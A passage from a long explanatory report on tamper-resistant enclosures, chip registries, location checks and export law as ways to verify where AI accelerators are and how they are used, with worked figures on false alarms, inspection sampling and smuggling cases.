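A detection threshold that works for one enclosure may be far too low for a fleet. Suppose 100,000 enclosures each compare a reading with the threshold ten times a second. In a year they carry out

100,000 × 10 × 31.5 million ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tests

For the whole fleet to have only one false alarm a year, the chance of a false alarm in each test must be about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If the noise in each reading is independent and normally distributed, the threshold must be about 7.5 standard deviations above the average.

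| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a year in the fleet |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 million |
| 6 | 31,000 |
| 7 | 40 |
| 7.5 | 1 |

The number falls so steeply as the threshold rises that a small increase seems to solve the problem. If each enclosure checked 128 values, as the Immler cover does, instead of one, raising the threshold from 7.5 to about 8.1 would be enough.

The same steepness makes the false-alarm rate sensitive to errors in the noise estimate. If the noise is 10% larger than the designer thought, a threshold of 7.5 standard deviations is really 6.8, and the fleet has about 145 false alarms a year instead of one.

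Drift is a bigger problem because it means the readings are no longer independent. Suppose a cooling fault shifts the readings in every enclosure by two standard deviations for an hour. Only 5.5 standard deviations then separate the average reading from the threshold, and the fleet would have about 68 false alarms in that hour. A shift of eight standard deviations would trigger every enclosure it reached, almost at once. The designer therefore has to worry more about events that affect a whole building, such as a failed chiller or a power surge, than about random noise. If the alarm disables chips permanently, one such event could destroy a data centre's entire stock of chips.

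A trial could not easily rule this out. If 100 enclosures ran for a year without a false alarm, the true rate could still plausibly be three a year per 100 enclosures, or 3,000 a year in a fleet of 100,000. The trial would also need to include the rare events that cause large drifts, so engineers should create them by cutting the coolant, switching the load abruptly and heating the room.

#### Averaging takes time

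Averaging several readings makes a sensor more sensitive. If the noise is independent between readings, the standard deviation of the average of *n* readings is √*n* times smaller than that of a single reading.

If an attacker shifts the sensor's reading by five standard deviations of its noise, a single reading has only a 0.6% chance of crossing a detection threshold of 7.5 standard deviations. Averaging four readings halves the noise, so the same shift becomes ten standard deviations. With the threshold still at 7.5, the chance of detection rises to 99.4%. However, at ten readings a second, the measurement takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, which may be too slow to erase a key before the attacker reaches it.

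One solution is to run a fast check for large changes, such as a cut trace, alongside a slower one that averages many readings to detect careful tampering, such as a repaired hole. Averaging does not remove drift, because drift shifts all the readings in the same direction.

### What would owners pay?

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that flexHEG could add 1% to 2% to the cost of AI hardware in ordinary circumstances before it became a significant burden. They put the limit at 5% if regulations required flexHEG, and 20% if the highest levels of a company or government supported it. MIRI assumes that an NVL72 rack costs $4 million, so the limits per rack would be $40,000 to $80,000, $200,000 and $800,000, respectively. That money has to cover both the enclosure and the guarantee processor.

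The materials may be fairly cheap. MIRI estimates that the parts for its design would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware. Filters that block hidden signals in the power cables would probably cost more than the metal walls. But MIRI's estimate comes from a three-week study of a design that nobody has built, and it doesn't include guards or a mesh that detects drilling. Inspections could also be expensive, because taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

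Lost capacity may cost more than the enclosure. In the example of the sealed rack, the average loss of 3% from broken GPUs already exceeds the limit for ordinary circumstances. Supervising 1,500 repairs a year, even at $2,000 each, would cost $3 million, which is less than 0.1% of the price of 100,000 GPUs. An enclosure that allows supervised repairs, or whose sealed trays are easy to swap, is therefore likely to cost less overall than one that nobody may ever open.

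Petrie and colleagues also allow several chips to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. This would spread the fixed cost across the chips, but the processor would have more traffic to check.

### Retrofit or redesign?

A chip manufacturer can integrate flexHEG into its next design, or another company can add it to existing hardware. Integration takes much longer but gives better security, because the guarantee processor can read the chip's data directly and an owner would struggle to separate the processor from the chip.

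Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. If manufacturers started work in January 2027, chips without flexHEG would drop out of frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate depends on the stock of AI chips continuing to grow quickly, and slower growth would keep older chips relevant for longer. Adding CNAS's 2024 estimate of development time to the roughly four years it expected the chips to take to become widespread gives a similar total.

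A retrofit could protect chips that are already in use. It would also suit a treaty agreed at short notice between rival states, some of which might have accelerators that no Western manufacturer had designed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure would take two to ten person-years of work, or five months to two years for a team of five. They expect it to be deployable within one to three years, but this estimate does not cover an enclosure that could withstand a state acting openly.

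The enclosure is a small part of the total effort. They estimate that the guarantee processor and the software that checks workloads would take about another 50 to 80 person-years. They suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for the whole programme and think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes the more modest goal of building a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, which would take three years and about $30 million. Industry would then have to turn it into a product. If such a programme started in January 2027, the prototype would be ready around the beginning of 2030.

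### Where the prototypes stand

Petrie and Aarne chose 2027 because developers planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use the same buildings and hardware for years afterwards. As of December 2026, the public record includes prototypes of separate parts but no tested enclosure for a current accelerator.

TamperSec is a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware. A hiring notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong describes a product that is supposed to prevent modifications as small as a few nanometres to AI chips. The company was looking for an engineer to design and prototype the product's sensor layers. As of December 2026, TamperSec has no publicly known test results or deployments.

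Another team reports in the online directory of Protocol Labs, a technology company, that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other events, and has raised seed funding. The team does not say in its entry what the prototypes could detect or how much heat they could handle.

The flexHEG power-measurement prototype and the explosives tests presented at BSides Las Vegas covered other parts of the system, not the enclosure.

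Sealed servers exist outside AI. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* presents the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first server for cloud data centres with a level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2. This makes a sealed AI server more plausible but does not show how to cool a chip that draws about a kilowatt.

Other sources describe AI enclosures as unfinished. In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (Davidad) broke the design into six problems, including the sensor-covered wall and the mechanism that disables the chip, and said they were "still not all completely solved". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed solutions.

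Unless a secret government project is further along, a large deployment of tamper-responsive enclosures in 2027 is very unlikely, because a manufacturer would still have to test the design, build a production line and persuade data-centre operators to install the product. Tamper-evident seals and cameras could be ready much sooner because the components already exist.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts around existing AI hardware, with guards and inspectors to make sure that everything is wired correctly. Seals, PUFs and signing keys would still be useful, but none of them would be the only defence against tampering. The system would work only while the owner kept admitting inspectors, so it could verify a treaty but not enforce one after a state had withdrawn.

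## Where do enclosures fit in securing the chip supply chain?

An enclosure's main use in the supply chain is to keep a chip's signing key with the chip, so that location checks and licences apply to the real hardware. Its protection starts when somebody closes it and ends when somebody opens it, so it cannot correct anything that went wrong earlier. It also does not stop a smuggler from shipping a sealed server to China. No US export measure in force or close to passing in December 2026 is known to require physical tamper protection.

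### From design to disposal

An accelerator passes through many companies. Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the silicon, and companies such as Supermicro build the servers. The table shows the supply chain for one accelerator that gets its enclosure after board assembly.

| Stage | Main threat | Main measure | Does the enclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | A hidden backdoor or a weak security feature | Independent review of the design | No |
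| **Fabrication** | Altered circuits, or working chips sold as rejects | Tests on samples, and counts of chips per silicon wafer | No |
| **Packaging** | An added part, or a copy of the signing key | A key that the chip generates itself, and X-rays of samples | No |
| **Board assembly** | An implant or a substitute component | Encrypted links, and electrical comparison with trusted boards | No |
| **Sealing** | An insider who seals altered hardware or removes units first | Witnesses, counts and a reference measurement | Protection starts here |
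| **Shipping** | Theft, or alteration on the way | Tracking, and a check on arrival | Against alteration, but not theft |
| **Installation** | A buyer who is a front for somebody else | Checks on the buyer, and a first location check | Only by protecting the key |
| **Repair** | Alteration while the enclosure is open, or a false report of failure | Supervision, and return of failed parts | Only between repairs |
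| **Resale** | A new owner who may not have the chip | A registered transfer and a new licence | Only by protecting the key |
| **Disposal** | A "scrapped" chip that goes back into use | Witnessed destruction | A little, by confirming which unit it is |

Sealing a chip in an enclosure preserves whatever is already inside, including any backdoor. If the designer built in the backdoor, every genuine unit has it, so comparing units will not expose it. Governments therefore often try to avoid suppliers they distrust instead of searching for backdoors. A 2022 US law bars federal agencies from buying products with chips from certain Chinese manufacturers. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, Congress was concerned that adversaries could introduce hardware backdoors and malicious firmware during production. Regulators proposed detailed rules for the ban in February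 2026.

Sealing also doesn't help detect chips that left the supply chain before they could be sealed. Suppose a factory packages 100,000 accelerators and records 3,000 as rejects. If 1,000 of the rejects work, an insider can sell them, and the 97,000 accelerators that weren't rejected will still pass every later check. To prevent this, an auditor has to account for each unit as sealed, in stock or destroyed. The auditor can also compare the factory's output with the high-bandwidth memory delivered to it, since every package needs a fixed number of memory stacks.

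Giving each chip its identity as early as possible makes it easier to track. If the manufacturer registers a chip's public key during packaging, a chip that never reaches the sealing line will show up as missing. Sealing early also helps. A sensor layer bonded to the silicon, like the one AMD plans, protects the chip before any server maker handles it, whereas an enclosure around a rack is added only after several companies have handled the chip.

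An undeclared chip has no entry, seal or key on file, so none of these measures can find it. Investigators have to rely on informants or on signs such as unexplained power consumption. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, $100 million buys 2,500 chips.

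### Connecting the chip to its record

A chip registry is a database with an entry for every accelerator. An entry could contain the chip's public key, its owner and permitted location, the reference measurement of its enclosure, and its history of repairs. A combined system could then work like this:

1. When the server starts, a circuit measures the enclosure's wall and makes the signing key available only if the wall is intact.
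2. Secure boot checks the firmware.
3. The chip signs a statement with its firmware version and meter reading, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
4. A server near the permitted location times a signed reply from the chip.
5. If the results are satisfactory, the verifier issues a licence for the next 30 days.
6. Inspectors visit a random sample of machines, examine the enclosures, and ask each machine to sign a fresh number.

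The last step is better than reading serial numbers because a label is much easier to move to another machine than a key inside a sealed enclosure.

Without the enclosure, a skilled owner could tamper with the key or the meter, and the rest of the system would certify false information. The enclosure is also of little use without the other measures. If an intact box can't be identified, an inspector can tell that nobody has opened it, but not whether it is the right box.

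The registry can also expose some copied keys. If devices in two cities respond with the same key in the same minute, at least one is a fake. A careful smuggler would avoid this overlap by never reconnecting the real chip to the verifier.

No public registry of this kind exists for AI chips. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered for the annual US defence bill, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could also help to verify a later treaty. That seems right, because a verifier who starts counting only when a treaty is signed has to trust the owners' figures for all the chips they already have.

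### Locating a chip by signal delay

If a signed reply arrives a time *t* after the server sent the challenge, the chip's distance from the server is at most

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, or 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two accounts for the journey in both directions.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has to show that its chips have not gone to China, and the verifier has a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even at the speed of light, a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and cables rarely follow a straight line. If the cable between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur is 450 kilometres long, the round trip takes 4.5 milliseconds, which leaves more than 8 milliseconds for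 the chip to sign its reply and for delays in network equipment.

A late reply proves very little because network congestion can make a chip look farther away than it is, so the verifier should repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply also adds 150 kilometres to the calculated distance. Kuala Lumpur is far enough from China that this hardly matters, but Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the border. To show that it is outside China, a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a local server within about a millisecond, which may not be enough time to sign.

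The method also benefits honest owners because, according to CNAS, it can confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing the chip's precise location or how the owner is using it.

The test locates the key rather than the chip, so a smuggler who copies the key can defeat it. Forwarding each challenge from a computer in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in China doesn't work, because the signal still has to travel to China and back. But if the key is in a separate security chip on the board, the smuggler may not need to copy it. They could unsolder the security chip, leave it running in Malaysia and ship the accelerator to China, provided the accelerator works without it.

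The key has to be impractical to copy and impossible to separate from a working accelerator. A manufacturer can do much of this by putting the key on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits. An enclosure around the chip makes it harder to reach the silicon with the tools needed to read the key. An enclosure is also the only practical way to hold a separate security chip and an existing accelerator together in a retrofit.

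### How many devices to inspect

Location checks cannot show whether somebody has altered a machine that is still in the right place. For this the verifier needs inspections, and a random sample may be enough. If a share *f* of the devices is altered, each randomly chosen device has a 1 − *f* chance of being unaltered. The chance that *n* inspected devices include at least one altered device is therefore

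*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

as long as the sample is small compared with the fleet. With 300 inspections and 1% of the devices altered, *P* is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95%. If only 0.1% are altered, it is 26%.

Inspectors may also miss an alteration. If they recognise each one with probability *q*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *qf*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies both formulas to a fleet of 100,000 devices.

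| Altered devices | Chance that 300 inspections expose one | The same, if inspectors recognise half of alterations | Perfect inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | 78% | About 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | 14% | About 3,000 |

The size of the fleet barely affects the chance of finding an altered device. If the same share of devices is altered, inspecting 300 out of a million is almost as likely to find one as inspecting 300 out of 100,000.

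These figures favour the verifier if the rule limits large training runs. To finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations within ten months, an owner needs about 10,000 unrestricted H100s. In this fleet, 29 good inspections would probably find at least one of them. An owner with only 100 altered chips could well go undetected through 300 inspections, but the run would take about 80 years.

If the alteration leaves no recognisable sign, *q* is zero, and so is *P*, however large the sample. Inspectors will also wrongly suspect some unaltered devices. If they do so 1% of the time, a sample of 300 unaltered devices will produce about three false suspicions, and somebody has to examine those devices more closely before accusing the owner.

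#### Chips that the owner reports as lost

The owner can also remove altered chips from the pool that inspectors sample. Suppose it alters 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, moves 900 of them to a secret site and reports them as broken and scrapped. Only 100 altered chips remain among the 99,100 that inspectors can check. The chance of finding at least one with 300 inspections falls from 95% to 26%.

The 900 reports might not look suspicious, because a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose up to about 1,500 a year to genuine failures. This estimate uses the Llama 3 failure rate and assumes that one hardware interruption in ten permanently disables a GPU. The verifier should therefore keep a chip in the registry until somebody has identified and destroyed its remains. If the owner cannot produce a chip, the verifier can count it as running at full capacity. The 900 missing chips would then add about 11%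 of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run to the owner's recorded computation each year.

The timing of inspections matters as much as their number. The Huizenga text accepts "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, and calls for inspections at random times or at very short notice.

### What an enclosure would have changed for smugglers

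CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

Enclosures alone would have made no difference, because the smuggler could have moved the chips to China and they could have worked there with every seal intact. Inspecting a larger sample would not have helped either, because the chips were genuine and in the right place during the inspection, and the smuggler moved them afterwards.

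Daily location checks would probably have revealed the move within a day or two. The smuggler could have disconnected the chips and claimed that they had failed, but the loss of all 2,400 would have been hard to explain, because a fleet of that size would normally lose at most about 36 chips a year at the failure rate used above.

The enclosure matters if the smuggler responds by copying the keys to fake devices in Malaysia. The illustrative costs used earlier were $20 million to develop a method and $10,000 to open each device, so extracting 2,400 keys would cost $44 million. The chips themselves would cost $96 million at $40,000 each, so the attack would raise the smuggler's costs by 46%. For the next 2,400 chips, the method would already exist and the increase would be 25%. Whether this deters smuggling depends on how much more Chinese buyers will pay, and a government could cover the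 cost.

Licences would limit the damage further, though neither they nor location checks would recover the smuggled chips. If each licence lasted 30 days, the chips could work for at most 1.7 million chip-hours before they stopped, about 2.5% of what a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run requires. The enclosure would protect the meter and the key that the licence depends on.

The reseller would not have learned from any of this that its customer was a front. A shell company takes a few thousand dollars and a few hours or days to set up, according to CNAS, while investigators may need years to uncover it and add it to the Commerce Department's blacklist. This is why checks that continue after delivery are attractive.

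In a more recent and far larger case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The accused include a co-founder of Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, even $2 billion would buy 50,000 accelerators.

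These are allegations, but they suggest a problem with sealing trays or racks, because a server maker would probably do the sealing. A dishonest manager there could remove chips before sealing and report them as damaged, or enrol an altered server so that its reference measurement includes the alteration. The enclosure's sensors would then detect nothing wrong. It would be safer if the chip designer registered each chip before delivery and someone outside the server company witnessed the sealing and enrolment.

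Prosecutors also charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. If the chips were registered and connected, location checks could expose this route in the same way as in the 2,400-chip case.

### Easier exports for chips with stronger security

Chipmakers have little commercial reason to pay for a feature that mainly restricts their customers. CNAS proposes to create an incentive through conditional export licensing. The Commerce Department would define a set of security and governance features, and hardware with those features would be exempt from new export restrictions.

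The argument is that the Commerce Department restricts whole categories of chips because it has no reliable way to find out who holds a chip after export or how they use it. These restrictions burden harmless customers and encourage foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their products. If a chip could prove its location, or could not join a cluster large enough to train an advanced model, the department could permit more sales without losing as much control.

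Relaxing export controls for more secure chips has some official support. In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and said it might exempt such products from some controls. The 2025 text of the Senate's Chip Security Act suggested that better chip security could allow faster and larger shipments to more international partners. The Huizenga text would have Commerce recommend where it could relax controls for chips with security mechanisms.

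An exemption could also give manufacturers a reason to pay for the enclosure. If the enclosure added 5% to the price of a $4 million rack, a manufacturer would spend the $200,000 to make a sale it would otherwise lose. This works only if chips without enclosures remain restricted, because otherwise customers will buy the cheaper version.

The main risk is that exports are hard to reverse. If someone finds a cheap way to open the enclosures after 100,000 chips have gone abroad, Commerce can stop further shipments but cannot recall those chips. Expiring licences would reduce this risk, unless the same attack also defeats them. The exemption should therefore depend on tests of how much each device costs to break, not just on whether it has a particular feature.

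CNAS considers country-level location checks ready to implement. These checks could justify somewhat easier sales to countries where the main concern is smuggling by private companies, but not to a state that might extract the keys itself. CNAS expects that withstanding such an attacker would take investment by both government and industry.

### US law and rules in December 2026

On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced limits on sending advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Chinese companies have trained AI models on computers there, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that new rules on remote access took effect two days later. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers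 to Reveal GPU Locations* says these rules require a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them. Press accounts of the rules describe controls on shipments and access but don't mention physical tamper protection.

Neither an enclosure nor a location check can stop someone from using a chip remotely. A sealed accelerator in Malaysia can pass every check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Sensors inside the enclosure might reveal that the chip is training a model, but someone still has to identify the customer.

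#### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as optional software. The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia did not give a timetable for the requirement or an exact method for verifying location. However, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system uses communication delays.

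The announcement followed a long dispute about feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found in September that signal-based location checks were also the cheapest option.

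According to Nvidia's technical description, Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU's identity using a program on the customer's server. The program collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia compares the measurements with the values expected for genuine firmware, daily or on demand. This attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, so for those older chips the verifier has to rely more on software running on the customer's machine.

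Neither the announcement nor the technical description requires a sealed enclosure. The tool should make ordinary smuggling harder, especially for a company that cannot extract keys from a modern GPU. It protects against a state with a hardware laboratory only as well as the chip protects the key.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had a good chance of passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills in the package had changed very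 little in the negotiations.

The text of the Act that Huizenga offered in June is more flexible than the chip-tracking requirement that news reports often describe. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. A signal-based location check or periodic on-site audits would qualify. A reliable company could also confirm that all its chips were accounted for, if it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal.

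The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and it does not require an enclosure. However, its definition of a chip security mechanism includes physical mechanisms, so a company might be able to use a sealed enclosure to help it comply. An enclosure that erases keys would probably fit the text better than one that destroys the chip.

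The June version also weakens a requirement that matters for tampering. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location could not be confirmed, including cases with evidence of tampering. The rule now "may include" this duty.

Within two years of the Act becoming law, Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering, including their effects on performance, the new vulnerabilities they might introduce, and what it would cost an attacker to defeat them on a large scale. Nobody has yet published that last figure, the cost per device, for AI hardware. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms within another two years. If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms and Commerce used all the time allowed, it might not require physical tamper protection until December 2030, and it could decide not to require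 it at all.

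## Would chip owners and rival governments trust the enclosure?

A government is unlikely to trust a sealed AI chip designed by a rival if it isn't allowed to open the chip. In 2025 China accused Nvidia of building tracking and shutdown functions into its chips, even though those chips had no sealed enclosure. The most promising solution is to treat the AI chip as untrusted and rely on simpler equipment that both sides can inspect, but this is still only a proposal.

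The verifier fears that the prover has altered the device to sign false reports. The prover fears that the device will copy the prover's secrets, corrupt its work or stop on a command from abroad, which security engineers would call failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Davidad argues that owners of flexHEG devices should be able to count on confidentiality and integrity whatever updates arrive later. Owners can't be promised full availability, because a governing authority is supposed to be able to block forbidden computations even if the owner resists. They get a weaker promise that the device will refuse work only under policies the authority has disclosed.

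Sealing the device makes the conflict worse. An owner who suspects a hidden transmitter would want to open the device and probe its circuits while it runs. Someone trying to steal the signing key would do the same, so the enclosure has to treat both as attackers.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator said in a statement that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature "tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies", and it asked the company for an explanation and documents (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). It gave no technical findings of its own, so the statement does not establish that the H20 had a backdoor. But the regulator also noted that US lawmakers had called for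 tracking in exported chips, which made the suspicion reasonable.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*, Reber called such functions a gift to hackers, but accepted tools like "find my phone" because users know about and control them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he compared kill switches and backdoors to the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s US plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access, and to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

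Reber's case is strongest against secret functions and controls with a single point of failure. The flexHEG design would publish its functions and could require several states to approve a restriction. It would still fail Reber's test of user control, because it could not let owners switch off the restrictions. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in reassuring China, since the halt in H20 sales had cut about $8 billion from its revenue forecast.

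Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, in December 2025 it was developing location software that customers could choose to install, and it denied that this would give the US access to secure systems. A year later it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its tracking tool. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia also promised three compliance and security officers who would report directly to its chief executive. Compulsory tracking is harder to defend as a tool the customer controls, although it is not a kill switch.

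China barred state-funded data centres from using foreign accelerators. By August 2026 it was approving purchases of Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, and most of the chips the US had licensed them to buy had to stay outside the mainland. It is hard to tell how much of this policy is meant to protect security and how much is meant to help Chinese chipmakers. The US gives China another reason for suspicion by requiring every H200 to pass through US territory for inspection on its way to China. If someone altered a chip there, an enclosure added later would protect the alteration.

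The worry extends beyond China. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), a column in India's Business Standard, describes remote shutdown as a threat to national sovereignty. It also notes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation. But the fear is about what a manufacturer could do in a future crisis, so denials about today's chips cannot settle it.

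### Can the owner check what is inside?

Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open, so that anyone can search it for spying functions. Such searches work best for software. Davidad cites HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs by proving mathematically that it meets its specification.

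Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that physical defences are harder to prove correct. They also recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, even though outside experts could read both. And a published design shows the owner only what the factory was supposed to make.

Checking what the factory made requires taking chips apart. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory would have to photograph one layer, strip it off and repeat. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a buyer could examine dozens and still not be certain about the ones it keeps.

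Random sampling can at least give a probability of finding an altered device, calculated as it is for fleet inspections. Aarne and Petrie would test one finished device in a thousand, but inspectors might fully image only some of those because of the cost. The table's figures apply only if examining an altered device always reveals the alteration.

| Altered devices | Chance of discovery if inspectors image 1 in 1,000 | If they image 1 in 10,000 |
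|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Sampling protects a verifier against an owner who needs thousands of altered chips much better than it protects an owner against a spy, who may need only one altered device in the right server.

Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random, which would make it harder for a spy to get altered devices to a particular customer. If a spy hid ten altered devices among 100,000, a customer who bought 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of receiving any of them. The customer would have to witness the draw, because otherwise it would have to trust whoever made the list of assignments.

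### Building the device together

Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A false certificate would then require a flaw in both. The blocs could also build two enclosures, one inside the other, so that an intruder would have to defeat both. Other countries could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

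But if the device locks down whenever the processors disagree, each bloc could use a backdoor in either processor as a kill switch, producing a wrong output on command to stop the rival's chips. Two enclosures also mean two sources of false alarms. Aarne and Petrie describe an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% of the hardware's cost as tolerable. The 10% figure is twice the limit that Petrie and Aarne set for ordinary regulation, though well below the 20% they thought possible with top-level government support.

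Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a motive to build enclosures that the owner cannot break into. Aarne and Petrie reject this for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other bloc. An enclosure with a destructive tamper response carries a similar risk, because its maker could hide a timer in it that triggers the response.

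Joint design deals with hidden flaws more directly. Engineers from both sides would have to justify every choice to each other, so a component without a good explanation would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think joint design is especially important for the enclosure, whereas the processor could build on existing open projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design.

The factory needs similar safeguards. Representatives of each bloc would watch production, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips. Some machines might need a representative's authorisation before making a different design. An attacker would have to get past the observers, the tests and the random samples, which is much harder than bribing one engineer.

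Letting rivals watch a chip being made is realistic for a small security chip but much less so for the accelerator. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to secret methods, and Harack and colleagues expect both the companies and their governments to resist.

### Simpler hardware at the boundary

Harack and colleagues therefore propose putting the trusted hardware between the AI chips and the outside world, for example in the network equipment of a rack. A device that only records and checks traffic may not need the newest manufacturing process. The two sides could make it together in an older factory, or examine finished chips that are simple enough to image reliably. Here is one way it could work:

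1. The boundary device calculates a hash of all data that enters or leaves the rack. A hash is a short fingerprint that is extremely hard to match with different data. The device sends it to the verifier.
2. The owner stores the data.
3. The verifier later selects some of the hashes, and the owner sends the matching data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides control.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes and test whether the work complied with the treaty.
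5. Only the result leaves the data centre.

The verifier never sees the data, and the owner cannot replace it later. If the parties cannot agree on one boundary device, the prover, the verifier and a third party could each supply one. All three devices would calculate the same hashes, and a mismatch would alert all the parties. Unlike the paired guarantee processors, these devices would not have to stop the chips if their results differed.

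An enclosure is still necessary, because an extra cable or radio transmitter could bypass the boundary. The owner could also hide information in data that looks like noise, such as the last digits of long numbers. The neutral data centre is a bigger problem, because both sides would send it their most sensitive material, and Harack and colleagues accept that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

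They estimate that parties could design and deploy off-chip hardware in as little as several months. That looks optimistic compared with Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure alone. Adding new functions to the AI chips would take even longer.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

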